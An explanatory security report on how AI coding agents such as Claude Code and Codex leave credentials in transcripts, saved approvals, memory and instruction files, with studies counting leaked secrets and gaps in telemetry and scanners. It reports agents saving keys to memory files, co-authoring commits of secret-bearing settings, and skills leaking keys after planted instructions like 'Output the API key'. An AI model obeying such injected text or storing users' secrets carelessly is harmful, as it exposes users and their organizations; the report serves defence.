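The most sensitive file comes from Claude Code's `/heapdump` command, which writes the contents of the program's memory to disk to help diagnose high memory use. According to Anthropic, the file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held. On a Mac, that could include the login that Claude Code otherwise keeps in the encrypted Keychain. Neither the 30-day clean-up nor `claude purge` removes these files. They are rare because somebody has to run the command, but people usually run it because they want help with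 a problem, so they may well send the file to someone.

Ordinary debug logs are less of a worry. Claude Code writes them only when debugging is on and deletes them after 30 days. Codex keeps its diagnostics in local stores of limited size and writes a plaintext log only if the user chooses a folder for it. OpenAI's example uses `./.codex-log`, which is in the developer's current folder. If the current folder is in a code repository, the developer has to remember to keep the log out of commits.

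Claude Code also gives the agent a scratchpad, a temporary folder for helper scripts and intermediate results. The agent can create and change files there without a permission prompt. If it writes a script to test the login, with the password inside, the script stays as long as the session's transcript does, unless the operating system clears its temporary files first. `claude purge` doesn't clear the scratchpad, so a developer who purges the project after finding the password in a transcript may leave the script behind. A session has a scratchpad only if the user signs in with a claude.ai account and uses Anthropic's API.

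### Keys in instruction and memory files

To avoid repeating a login, a developer may write it in the agent's instruction file. Claude Code reads instructions from `CLAUDE.md` at the start of every session, and Codex reads them from `AGENTS.md`. Developers can keep one version in the project, for the whole team, and another in their home folder. The agent could use a line such as "the staging login is deploy / plum-kettle-42" from either file.

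The project version is the more dangerous place for a password, since teams normally commit that file to the repository. But a password in the home folder's version can spread too. Anthropic says that a transcript can include the instruction files Claude Code loaded, so each new session may write another copy of the password. The 30-day limit on old transcripts then does little, because new ones keep copying the password for as long as it is in the file.

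An agent can also write such a note itself. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises users to ask Codex for a retrospective when it makes the same mistake twice, and to update `AGENTS.md`. This is good advice for most mistakes, but after a failed login the most useful correction might be the password, which the agent could then write into the file.

Claude Code has an auto memory feature, in which the model writes notes for its own later sessions. The notes are in a `memory` folder among the project's transcripts, but the 30-day clean-up doesn't delete them, so a password in a note stays until somebody removes it. In versions before 2.1.228, the clean-up could delete old notes in subfolders. Subagents can also have memory files, and Anthropic marks those that belong to a project as files to commit.

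It is hard to say how often any of this happens. The documentation shows that the files can hold a key and that agents reload them, but it doesn't show that agents write keys there.

### Where the records are

The table lists the main files, with the date of the documentation or report behind each row. The exporters for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI don't send the files themselves to a central log. "Partly" in the last column means an administrator can turn on events that contain some of the same text.

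The entry for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has the least detail. Vaughan lists it among the tools that Netwrix found storing login tokens and API keys in plaintext, but doesn't say where Cursor stores them or for how long. The row for Kimi Code CLI comes from Moonshot AI's *Data locations*. That agent keeps its session history and login credentials under the same folder, so anyone who copies the folder to a new machine copies both.

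| Writer | Location | Contents | Default lifetime | Exported centrally | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/<session>.jsonl` | Transcript | 30 days; no limit for Desktop and Cowork sessions | Partly | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/history.jsonl` | Every typed prompt | Until deleted | Partly | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Code | `tool-results/` in the session's folder | Large tool outputs | 30 days | Partly | Oct 2026 |
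| Claude Code | `~/.claude/file-history/` | Files as they were before edits | 30 days | No | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/shell-snapshots/` | Aliases, functions, shell options | Until exit; 30 days after a crash | No | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project | Approved commands | Until edited | Partly | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Code | `~/.claude/projects/<project>/memory/` | The agent's notes | Until deleted | Partly | Nov 2026 |
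| Claude Code | Files ending in `.heapsnapshot` | Conversation and credentials from memory | Until deleted | No | Nov 2026 |
| Codex | `~/.codex/history.jsonl` | Session history | No limit; optional size cap | Partly | May 2026 (location); undated (lifetime) |
| Codex | `~/.codex/shell_snapshots/` | Exported variables, aliases, functions | Not stated | No | July 2026 |
| Codex | `codex-tui.log` in a folder the user picks | Diagnostics | Off by default | No | May 2026 |
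| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/chats/` | Transcript, with reasoning summaries | 30 days | Partly | June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | `~/.gemini/tmp/<project_hash>/checkpoints` | Conversation and tool calls | Off by default | Partly | Undated |
| Copilot CLI | Text files and a database on the user's machine | Session data | Not stated | No | Undated |
| Kimi Code CLI | `~/.kimi-code/` | Session history, login credentials, logs | Not stated | Not stated | Undated |
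| Cursor | Not stated | Login tokens and API keys | Not stated | Not stated | May 2026 |

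## How often do these files hold working secrets?

A login cache nearly always holds a working secret until the login expires, but transcripts, saved approvals and instruction files hold one only if a secret passed through the session or somebody typed it in. In 2026, several security companies and university groups searched many files to find out how often that happens, mostly using files that developers had made public by accident.

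Their figures are easy to misread because a "secret" may be the password to a production database or a test login that works only on one laptop. Most of the researchers also didn't try the credentials they found, since logging in to a stranger's account may be illegal. Most of the counts are therefore of strings that look like real credentials, and an unknown share of those no longer work.

### Saved approvals on GitHub

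The largest count is of `.claude/settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code saves approved commands. The security company Apiiro searched public code on GitHub for this file from November 1 to 3, 2026, and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to the Japanese news article *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (IT Post, 2026). Of those copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) held a total of 1,379 secrets.

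Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it matched the key format of a known provider (636 values) or was a password or token that appeared with the address of a publicly reachable server (the other 743). The password `plum-kettle-42` from the earlier example has no recognizable format, so it would count only if the staging server in the same command were public. It would not count if it were for a database on the company's internal network, so these files probably hold more secrets than Apiiro counted.

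Database passwords were the most common type, with 379. There were also 122 service keys and 103 account tokens for Supabase (a company that hosts databases), 43 SSH logins to public servers, and 23 AWS keys. Some of these give very broad access, such as the database owner's password for a medical records app.

Apiiro did not try any of the credentials or connect to the servers, so nobody knows how many of the credentials work. One organization it notified confirmed that its key was still valid. Half of the files with secrets had been in their repositories for more than 217 days, long enough for their owners to have replaced the passwords. But the files were still in the main branches, so many owners probably hadn't noticed them, and a database password usually works until somebody changes it.

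Apiiro also looked beyond the current copies of the file:

- Git keeps earlier versions of every committed file. Those versions contained another 734 secrets, in 509 repositories, that the current copies no longer had.
- Teams commit a second file, `.claude/settings.json`, on purpose to share settings. Apiiro checked 76,011 copies and found secrets in 298 of them, or 0.4%.
- Some developers had committed agent transcripts, and some of those contained secrets too.

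The total was 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Deleting the file from a repository doesn't remove it from forks (copies under other accounts), and Apiiro found 211 forks that still held the same secrets as the originals.

Some news reports mistake the number of files, 1,122, for the number of secrets. The summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and "another 1,160" elsewhere, which would make 2,282. The local settings files held 1,379 secrets, so the correct total is 2,539. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) likewise refers to "roughly 1,100 exposed secrets". The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) correctly gives 1,122 as the number of public copies.

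Apiiro also counted by file when it ran two popular free secret scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. That means only 300 files triggered both scanners, so a company that relies on one of them would miss between 40% and 50% of the files. Scanners mostly look for known key formats, so they can miss a password in a command, which looks like any other word. The real miss rate may be higher, because the count excludes secrets that Apiiro's own method overlooked.

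Larger files are also much more likely to hold a secret. In *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that one in ten files over 8 kilobytes held a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. Each standing approval can add a rule to the file, so the large files probably belong to people who have used the agent on a project for months.

These rates don't carry over to other agents. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full approved command to a project file by default. Apiiro saw this with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the behavior comes from the harness rather than the model.

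### How the file got past git's ignore list

Claude Code tries to keep this file out of git by adding it to the user's global ignore list, so 104,185 public copies need some explaining. The list belongs to one user on one machine and doesn't travel with the project. As Cornelißen explains, that leaves several gaps:

- A developer may start working with Claude Code in an ordinary folder and turn it into a git repository later. Claude Code may then never have added the entry.
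- If the project moves to another computer, the ignore list there may have no such entry.
- Git's ignore rules apply only to files it isn't already tracking. After somebody has committed the file once, git picks up every new approval as an ordinary change, without any warning.

An entry in the project's own `.gitignore` file would travel with the project, but Claude Code doesn't add one.

The agent itself also contributed to this. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Claude Code's commit instructions warn the model about `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention Claude Code's own settings file.

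In a Hacker News reply on November 7, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved approvals. Cherny said the team was "looking into what we can do to prevent this" and that one idea was a basic secret scan inside Claude Code, but gave no date for a fix.

TechSpot reports that Cherny also said the public copies came about when "the files were manually created and checked in". That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Claude co-authored changes to the file in almost half of the repositories, but many of the files may have been first added that way. Once a developer commits the file by hand, git tracks it, and Claude's later commits can include it. The figure of 539 covers commits that changed the file and doesn't show who first added it.

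Cherny advised users to turn on GitHub's secret scanning and to use auto mode, in which classifiers, rather than a list of saved rules, handle routine permission prompts. Another commenter pointed out that auto mode can still save sensitive commands to the settings files. Cherny called this a "good catch".

A user had reported the problem to Anthropic long before this, in Claude Code's public bug tracker in August 2025. Later reports said that Claude Code sometimes failed to add the file to an ignore list, and that it could write sensitive commands to a different file that git didn't ignore. The tracker automatically closed all of these reports after 60 days without activity, and none led to a fix.

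ironPeak's blog post *Leaking secrets from the claud* (February 2026) warned that developers were pushing `.claude` folders with secrets to public repositories. A month earlier, UpGuard, a security company, had collected 18,470 public copies of the settings file to study the permissions in them, not the secrets. Apiiro's collection, ten months after UpGuard's, was more than five times as large. Growth in the use of Claude Code surely explains some of the difference, but the two companies may also have searched differently.

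### Why npm packages show a higher rate

A much larger share of the copies of this file in npm packages contain credentials. Lakera's *your ai coding assistant just shipped your api keys* describes a program that watched npm's public feed of changes and checked every new or updated package for the file. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained it. Lakera found credentials in 33 files from 30 of those packages.

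That is roughly one settings file in 13, or 8%, compared with 1.1% on GitHub. Of all the packages, it is about one in 1,550. The credentials included npm tokens for publishing packages, GitHub access tokens and tokens that give full control of a Telegram bot. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls them "live credentials", but Lakera's post doesn't mention testing any.

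Chance doesn't explain the difference between 8% and 1.1%. With 33 hits among 428, the true rate for packages like these is probably between about 5% and 11%, allowing for sampling error.

Lakera's and Apiiro's figures differ partly because they counted different things. Lakera included test logins for accounts on a developer's own machine. Apiiro would leave most of those out, because they match no provider's format and aren't paired with a public server.

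The mix of short and long files probably matters more. Suppose that 0.2% of short files and 10% of long files hold a secret, which is close to what Apiiro found at the two extremes. The overall rate would be about 1.2% in a collection with nine short files for every long one, and about 7.6% in a collection with three long files for every short one, even though a file of a given size is equally likely to hold a secret in both. GitHub has many small, quickly abandoned experiments, while an npm package is usually a project that its author worked on long enough to publish. This difference would fit the two results well, although Lakera didn't publish the sizes of its files.

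A settings file that git excludes can still be published in an npm package, because npm has its own exclusion rules. Publishing a package also requires npm credentials, and an agent that helps with publishing may well put a token in a command.

Both rates can be right for the files they describe, but neither is a general rate for Claude Code users. The npm sample may be somewhat closer to what is on developers' machines, since it includes files that git had kept private. However, it is small and covers only people who publish JavaScript packages.

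### Instruction files and MCP configuration

The best figures for instruction files come from Radware's *The New .env*, published in August 2026. Radware, another security company, collected about 100,000 of these files from some 45,000 public GitHub repositories and searched them with a deliberately broad set of text patterns, which flagged 24,441 files. Claude Haiku, a small language model, then sorted the matches into three groups: usable secrets for outside services, weak secrets such as a password for a test database on the developer's own machine, and false alarms.

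Radware's staff checked a sample of 210 of the model's verdicts by hand. About 88% of the secrets it had called usable were real, and none of 120 supposed false alarms turned out to be a secret. They then reviewed everything in the first two groups themselves and discarded the remaining mistakes. The results for the six most affected file types were:

| File type | Files scanned | With a usable outside secret | With any real credential, including weak ones |
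|---|---|---|---|
| `GEMINI.md` | 29,609 | 62 (0.21%) | 142 (0.48%) |
| `AGENT.md` | 14,289 | 24 (0.17%) | 99 (0.69%) |
| Copilot instructions | 15,000 | 8 (0.05%) | 79 (0.53%) |
| Copilot prompts | 15,000 | 6 (0.04%) | 23 (0.15%) |
| Windsurf rules | 9,788 | 5 (0.05%) | 11 (0.11%) |
| `QWEN.md` | 5,000 | 3 (0.06%) | 33 (0.66%) |

According to Radware's summary, about 0.7% of `AGENT.md` files, a common type, contained a real credential. Three quarters of those 99 files held only weak credentials, so about one `AGENT.md` file in 600 held a secret that would be of much use to a stranger.

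The nine file types that Radware scanned did not include `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads, or `AGENTS.md` (with an S), which Codex reads. These files may contain secrets at similar rates, since developers use them in the same way.

Unlike Apiiro, Radware tested whether keys still worked. It used free, harmless checks where providers offered them, such as a request that lists the available AI models. For databases, it ran a query that reads no data. Radware found that 60% of the keys it could test this way were live, including some for production databases.

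This is the most direct evidence that secrets in agents' files often work, but Radware doesn't say how many keys the 60% is based on. It mentions dozens of working Google keys, so the number can't have been tiny. Keys for AI services are also easy to check, and they may stay valid for longer or shorter than other secrets. If 60% of the roughly 100 usable secrets worked, about one instruction file in 1,500 would contain a working one.

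Radware also tried to find out who had put the secrets there. It traced each one to the commit that introduced it and looked for signs of an AI author, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. Only 10% to 16% of the commits had any, and Radware concludes that people typed most of the keys themselves. That is plausible, since a developer who wants the agent to use a key has a reason to paste it in. But the agents' real share could be higher, because a developer can copy text from an agent and commit it under their own name.

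In some cases an agent clearly did save the key to its own memory file. Radware found keys under the heading "Gemini Added Memories", where Gemini CLI stores things to remember for later sessions, but gives no count of these cases.

Configuration files for MCP servers seem to be a much larger source of public secrets. According to Radware, the security company GitGuardian found about 24,000 secrets in such files when it examined all public GitHub commits from 2025. That is more than nine times Apiiro's total, which isn't surprising because users put keys in MCP configuration on purpose but save them in approvals by accident. The 24,000 were less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found that year. The figure can't be converted to a rate and compared with the others without the number of configuration files GitGuardian examined.

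### Two studies of skills that print credentials

A skill can include scripts as well as instructions, and those scripts sometimes print a credential, usually because the author forgot to remove a debugging line. On an ordinary command line, that output isn't saved, but when an agent runs the script, the credential ends up in the transcript.

Two papers from 2026 give very different impressions of how often agent skills leak credentials by printing or logging them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) attributes 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it reports to printed or logged credentials. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues) calls such leaks rare.

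Chen and colleagues took a random tenth of the skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, which gave them 17,022. They narrowed these down in stages:

1. They searched the text and code for signs of risky credential handling, which left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of those with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, and recorded its network traffic, file writes and printed output. Some runs were ordinary. In others, the skill read outside content with a planted instruction such as "Output the API key."
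3. 1,427 skills showed something suspicious, and three of the researchers reviewed them by hand. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

The 437 careless skills had 1,371 separate issues, and 1,007 of those were credentials in printed output, logs or similar places. The 73.5% figure is therefore a share of issues, not of skills. The 1,007 issues came from 352 skills, or 2.1% of the sample.

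Li and colleagues checked all 48,682 skills on another marketplace, ClawHub, for these leaks by analyzing the code without running it. Their program traced whether data from a likely source of credentials, such as an environment variable, could reach a print command. It flagged 2,511 skills, 5.2% of the total. In 433 of those, the lines around the print command also contained signs of a credential. One of the researchers read all 433 and found that only 22 printed a secret. The others printed things like a server's address, the name of a variable or a key with most of its characters hidden.

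The program had also flagged 2,075 skills without such signs nearby. The researchers checked a random 100 of them and found six real leaks, which suggests about 125 in the whole group. Adding the 22 gives about 150 skills, or 0.3% of the marketplace.

The real disagreement is therefore between 2.1% and 0.3%, and differences in method probably explain much of it. Running a skill can reveal secrets that appear only while it runs, such as a token in a server's reply, and reading the code can easily miss those. Li and colleagues mention this advantage of running skills. In addition, more than half of the skills on ClawHub contain no code, which lowers any rate for the marketplace as a whole.

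Chen and colleagues also counted skills that leaked a credential only after reading a planted instruction, which the other study left out. These made up 237 of their 437 careless skills and behaved acceptably in ordinary runs. This is a real weakness, but it differs from a forgotten debugging line, and the agent that obeyed the instruction may be partly to blame. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the 352 skills belong to this group. Even if all 237 did, 115 would remain, or 0.7% of the sample. The two results would then differ by a factor of about two, which different marketplaces and methods could easily produce.

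A reasonable estimate seems to be that between 0.3% and 2% of skills print a user's secret in normal use. Neither study shows how many secrets reached real transcripts this way. That number also depends on how many people use each skill, since one popular skill with a forgotten debugging line could expose more secrets than a hundred rarely installed ones.

Only five of the 1,371 issues found in the study of SkillsMP were what it calls artifact leakage, meaning credentials in leftovers such as temporary files, caches and shell history. One skill for packaging Mac apps, for instance, wrote a private key to `/tmp/dev.key`. The low count doesn't mean that tools rarely leave credentials on disk. The researchers counted a leak only if the skill's stated purpose didn't require that use of the credential, so a cloud login that saves its token in the usual cache would not normally count. They also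 stopped each run after two minutes, used fake credentials, and ran only skills whose text or code had already looked suspicious.

### What about private machines?

Nearly all of these figures come from published files. Most files that agents and their tools leave behind are in the user's home folder and rarely get into a repository or package. These files include Claude Code's transcripts, Codex's shell snapshots and the cloud tools' token caches. There is no public collection of them to search, so the studies give no rate for them. Radware lists similar gaps in coverage in its own work, including private repositories, uncommitted files and secrets that users paste into a session.

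The public rates for settings and instruction files may be higher or lower than the private ones. People who commit their settings file by accident may also be careless with passwords, which would make the public rate higher. But developers sometimes check a project before publishing it, and GitHub blocks some recognizable keys when people push code to public repositories. Public repositories also contain many hobby projects with no production database. A company's private projects usually have one, and its developers may use an agent on the same project every day for a year. For these reasons, the rate inside companies could well be higher than 1.1%.

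The little direct evidence from private machines is anecdotal. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening a Claude Code settings file to fix an MCP server and finding 37 credentials in the approved commands. This shows how many can accumulate in one file without its owner noticing, but it is weak evidence about the typical developer, because people who look and find nothing seldom write about it.

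A low rate per file can also mean a high rate per person. Suppose a developer has used Claude Code in 20 projects, each with its own settings file. If each file independently had a 1.1% chance of containing a secret, the chance that at least one did would be about 20%. At Lakera's rate of 8%, it would be about 80%. The files aren't independent, though, because a developer who puts passwords in commands probably does so in every project. That would concentrate the secrets among fewer people. A security team that checks a handful of laptops could therefore find no secrets even if another laptop holds dozens.

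## Why does nobody monitor or rotate these files?

A large company usually has several controls that could detect a stray secret: the harness's telemetry, security software on laptops, data-loss prevention, repository scanning and the cloud provider's audit log. All of them miss the cache file from the login example, `~/.cloud/cache/4f1c.json`, because a program that the company allows creates the file in its usual folder, and the file stays there.

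### What each control watches

The harness's telemetry covers tool calls. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists five types of events that Claude Code and Cowork export, none of which is for a file write: requests to the model, errors, prompts, approval decisions and tool results.

In *Mind the Gap*, Holmwood (2026) compared this telemetry with Windows' record of which programs start. With most of Claude Code's logging options on, Holmwood asked it to run one harmless command. The harness put the command inside a longer PowerShell script, which also saved the current folder's path to a temporary file called `claude-pwd-ps-819c`. The telemetry contained the requested command but not the rest of the script. In another session, the harness started 26 programs on its own, including git commands and registry queries, and none of them appeared in the telemetry. The temporary file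 is harmless because it holds only a path, but the telemetry would also have missed a token written there.

Endpoint detection, the security software that records what programs do on a laptop, can detect file writes, but the volume of events is a problem. Holmwood's session with a single tool call produced about 900 process events, and Windows file events are far noisier. The records also have no tool-call identifier, so an analyst has to match them to the agent by the command's text or by which program started which.

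Security staff therefore rely on alerts, and routine file writes don't trigger any. Elastic's *Potential Secret Scanning via Gitleaks* is a detection rule for somebody running the secret scanner Gitleaks on a machine. The response steps include removing the program and replacing any secrets it found. Those secrets may have been in their files for a year before the search without causing an alert. (A security team that scans its own laptops with Gitleaks should expect to set off this rule.)

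Data-loss prevention checks what leaves the company, such as email attachments, uploads and copies to USB drives, so it doesn't check a cache file that stays in the home folder. When an agent's files do leave, they often go to a service the company already allows. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that developers at over 300 organizations had published more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub. Coding agents had attached the screenshots to code changes for review. Glow sells endpoint security, so it has an interest in the problem, but the case shows how a leak can look like ordinary work. Tools that search for text patterns also find nothing in a screenshot unless they can read text in images.

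Repository scanning reads the files that developers commit, so it never reaches the cache file. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the secrets it tracks appear only outside code repositories, for example in collaboration tools, and 4% appear both inside and outside. Repositories are not fully covered either. Robertson and Kosinski (2026), in *Guide to secret scanning*, cite a 2025 report by the research firm IDC, which found that organizations with secret scanning use it for only about half of their applications. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times as likely to contain a leak as public ones.

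This gap comes partly from where companies run the scanner. Gitleaks can scan ordinary files as well as repositories, according to its *README.md*, so a company could run it on home folders.

The cloud provider's audit log records what somebody does with a token, but not the file the token was stored in. It can also mislead an analyst about who acted. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, argues that giving an agent its own limited account covers only part of what it can access, because keys in settings files, logs and command-line sessions let it act under other identities. If an agent uses a colleague's key from an old file, the audit log will attribute the action to the colleague.

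### How a password gets past a scanner

A scanner can also miss a secret in a file it reads, as two popular ones did with 215 of the settings files in Apiiro's study. Scanners match text against rules, and the rules catch some kinds of secrets much better than others.

Keys with a fixed format are the easiest to detect. A GitLab access token starts with `glpat-` followed by 20 characters, and a rule in GitLab's *gitleaks.toml* matches that pattern. Ordinary text almost never fits it, so the rule raises few false alarms.

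Other keys have a format too common to identify them by itself. A Datadog key is 32 hexadecimal characters, which could also be a file's checksum. GitLab's *Rule Development Process* therefore tells rule writers to look for something like an assignment, with a name such as `dd_api_key` on the left, an operator such as `=` or `:`, and the secret on the right. *SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, has 134 rules for fixed formats and another 52 that require a vendor's keyword near the value.

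For everything else, scanners estimate how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string that each different character makes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The string `aaaaaaaa` scores 0, and a string of eight different characters scores 3. *SecretSifter* has a default threshold of 3.5. A string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, when no character repeats, so even a random eight-character password can't reach the threshold, which requires at least 12 characters.

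Gitleaks' *generic.toml*, a short rule file from the program's test data, combines these ideas. A line triggers an alert only if it contains a keyword such as `key`, `token` or `password`, then an operator, then a value of 10 to 150 characters with an entropy above 3.5, and then a quotation mark, a space, a semicolon or the end of the line. The table shows the results of applying this rule by hand to invented commands.

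| Text in the file | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `dbtool --password=q7Zt2mXw9LbR4vKc` | Found | Entropy is 4.0 |
| `dbtool --password q7Zt2mXw9LbR4vKc` | Missed | A space instead of an operator |
| `dbtool --password=plum-kettle-42` | Missed | Entropy is 3.24 |
| `dbtool -p Tr4in-7x` | Missed | No keyword, no operator, and too short |
| `curl -u deploy:plum-kettle-42 https://staging.example.com/health` | Missed | No keyword |
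| `Bash(dbtool --password=q7Zt2mXw9LbR4vKc)` | Missed | A closing parenthesis after the value |

A short password after a flag, as in the fourth row, fails nearly every condition. A lower threshold wouldn't help much. `plum-kettle-42` and the word `documentation` both have an entropy of 3.24, so a threshold low enough to catch the first would also report a harmless line such as `token_help: documentation`.

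The last row matters because Claude Code saves approvals in that form. When an approved command ends with a secret, a closing parenthesis always follows it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, found the same weakness in Gitleaks' rules for specific vendors. Mishra generated fake keys and placed them in twelve kinds of surrounding text, such as a quoted value, a web address or a list. Gitleaks 8.21.2 missed six of the nine key types it otherwise detected, including AWS and Stripe keys, when a comma, a closing parenthesis or an `&` followed the key. This may be one reason Gitleaks flagged only about half of the files with secrets in Apiiro's test.

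Scanners differ in what they miss. Mishra's own scanner never recognized a SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, which is about one key in 64. TruffleHog, the other scanner in Apiiro's test, handled the surrounding characters correctly but missed an AWS key ID unless the matching secret key was in the same file. GitHub's scanning likewise raises no alert for paired keys if the two halves are in different files. Requiring both halves prevents many false alarms, but these scanners would miss a pair if a script wrote each half to its own temporary file.

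Language models are better suited than text patterns to finding passwords without a set format. GitHub explains in *Finding leaked passwords with AI* that text patterns work well for keys with a strict format, and that it released a model-based detector for generic passwords in October 2024. As of February 2025, GitHub had left the detector out of its recommended configuration so that customers could control how they used AI (*Copilot secret scanning can be enabled through code security configurations*, 2025). The detector also searches repositories, so it wouldn't find a password in a home folder.

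Such passwords are easy to neglect even after somebody finds them, because many security teams first fix the secrets that an automatic check confirms are working. GitGuardian says no such check exists for 46% of critical leaked secrets, mostly generic ones such as passwords and private keys. Database passwords, the most common type in Apiiro's count, are a typical example of secrets without a check.

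### Who is responsible for the files?

The cloud provider wrote the login tool, the developer ran it, the IT department manages the laptop, and some other team may own the account that the cached token opens. None of them is assigned to check or delete the cache file. WyldCode's guide to cleaning up leaked secrets recommends that for every live credential, someone on the team should know who owns it, where it is used, what it can access, how to rotate it and what would break without it. Often nobody could even say who owns a refresh token in a hidden folder.

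The lecture slides from UT Austin make the user responsible for deciding when to rotate a secret and for approving every place where it may exist in plain text. They also require the agent to stop if a task would need a plaintext file. This is a sensible division, but users can't approve locations they don't know about. Many wouldn't realize that a cloud login on a Mac often requires a plaintext file.

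Files that look like ordinary configuration are especially easy to miss. Christian had assumed that a Claude Code settings file held only general patterns, such as permission to run any command beginning with `npm test`, but found 37 credentials in it, six of which needed immediate rotation. Developers have learned over the years to keep `.env` files private, but TechTalks notes that fewer know the `.claude` folder needs the same care. Steve Guiguere of Check Point Software told the site that AI platforms are likely to be "securable, but not necessarily secure by default", with customers responsible for the configuration.

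That leaves customers to keep track of defaults, which can change. Niemi says Cowork's events include full detail, but Anthropic says current versions send only metadata by default. A company that checked Cowork's logs when it first set them up could now be recording much less than it thinks.

Some of the files also come from programs that the security team never installed. An administrator can turn on Claude Code's telemetry for everyone through a managed settings file, as Anthropic documents, but this covers only Claude Code, and only on computers the company manages. A developer can add another agent, an editor extension or an MCP server in a minute or two, and an agent may install a command-line tool for a task. The security team doesn't know the new tool is there, so nobody adds its cache folder to a list of places to check.

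### What rotation can and can't fix

Many companies keep passwords and keys in a secrets manager, a service that stores them, hands them to programs and replaces them on a schedule. Suppose it replaces the staging password every 30 days. Each time, it sets a new password on the staging server and saves it in its own store. The manager has no list of the copies in transcripts, saved approvals and edit backups, but those copies all become useless if the server stops accepting the old password.

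Rotating a secret makes old copies useless only if the issuer cancels the old value. Some services let a customer have two valid keys at once, so that programs can switch from one to the other without an outage. If nobody deletes the old key after the switch, every copy of it still works.

If the project's `.env` file contains the new password, the agent's next session may copy that into a new transcript too. Rotating every 30 days therefore limits how long each copy works, but a working copy may be on the disk at almost any time.

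A secrets manager can rotate only the secrets stored in it. An API key that a developer pasted into an MCP configuration file and a refresh token from a browser login were probably never in the manager.

Figures for publicly leaked secrets suggest that even known leaks take a long time to fix. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, cited by Sonar, gives a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. According to WyldCode, GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. That is far more than a 94-day median would suggest, probably because Verizon's median covers only leaks that somebody eventually fixed, while GitGuardian's figure includes those that nobody fixed. Secrets in private files may last even longer, since an outsider is unlikely to find one and warn the owner.

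### When "temporary" is misleading

Temporary credentials are meant to solve this problem by expiring automatically, but a refresh token in the same file can keep replacing them, for up to 90 days in the case of `aws sso login`. An administrator who checks the file's `expiresAt` field the next morning would see an expired token and might conclude that the file is harmless.

According to OpenAI, Codex also renews its tokens during use, so an active session usually continues without another browser login. But some issuers replace the refresh token at each renewal and cancel the old one, so an old copy of the file may stop working sooner.

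The most reliable arrangement is for the issuer to revoke the credential as soon as the work is done. GitHub, for example, revokes its Copilot coding agent's GitHub token at the end of each session. Any copy left in a log or temporary file is then useless, even if nobody finds and deletes it.

### How many credentials work at once?

The effect of a credential's lifetime is easy to calculate with Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

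average number live = creation rate × average lifetime

The law holds for long-run averages when the rate is steady, whether the credentials arrive evenly or in bursts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents and tools write 50 credentials a day to files that nobody ever deletes.

| Written each day | How long each one works | Usable at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 different credentials | 1 hour | About 2 |
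| 50 different credentials | 90 days | 4,500 |
| 49 different credentials, plus 1 more | 1 hour for the 49, 90 days for the other | About 92 |
| 50 copies of one key | Until somebody rotates the key | 1 key, in every copy |

After a year there are 18,250 files in every case, so the number of files is a poor measure of the danger. In the third row, one long-lived credential a day accounts for 90 of the 92 that work. Most of a company's exposure may therefore come from the few logins it hasn't moved to one-hour tokens. If a file contains a refresh token, the formula should use the refresh token's lifetime.

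Each of the fifty copies of one key is another chance for someone to find the key, and after a year there are thousands of copies, but rotating the key once disables them all. With 4,500 different credentials, somebody has to know that each one exists and cancel it, possibly at dozens of issuers.

### Is this an acceptable risk?

Some engineers would argue that files only the developer's own account can read aren't worth this much trouble. Anthropic's reply to Silverfort about the Mac's Keychain used similar reasoning. Malware running under that account could wait for the next login, run the login tool itself or read secrets from a program's memory, so protecting the cache file would make developers' work harder without stopping the attacker.

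As with the Keychain, the argument is weaker for a brief intrusion, because a program's memory normally holds only what it is using at the time, while its files can hold everything it has used for months. Malware that runs for ten seconds can copy a transcript from three weeks earlier, and attackers have already collected agents' files this way. Operating systems also often restrict a program from reading the memory of another program run by the same user, but let it open that program's 0600 files.

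Secrets can also leave the laptop without any malicious software, in a backup, a commit or a container image. Someone who steals a backup disk a year later could still find them there. The developer behind ironPeak, who later wrote a scanner for this problem, had barely looked at Claude Code's commands before approving them, and only afterwards noticed that the settings file, which contained secrets, was in a repository.

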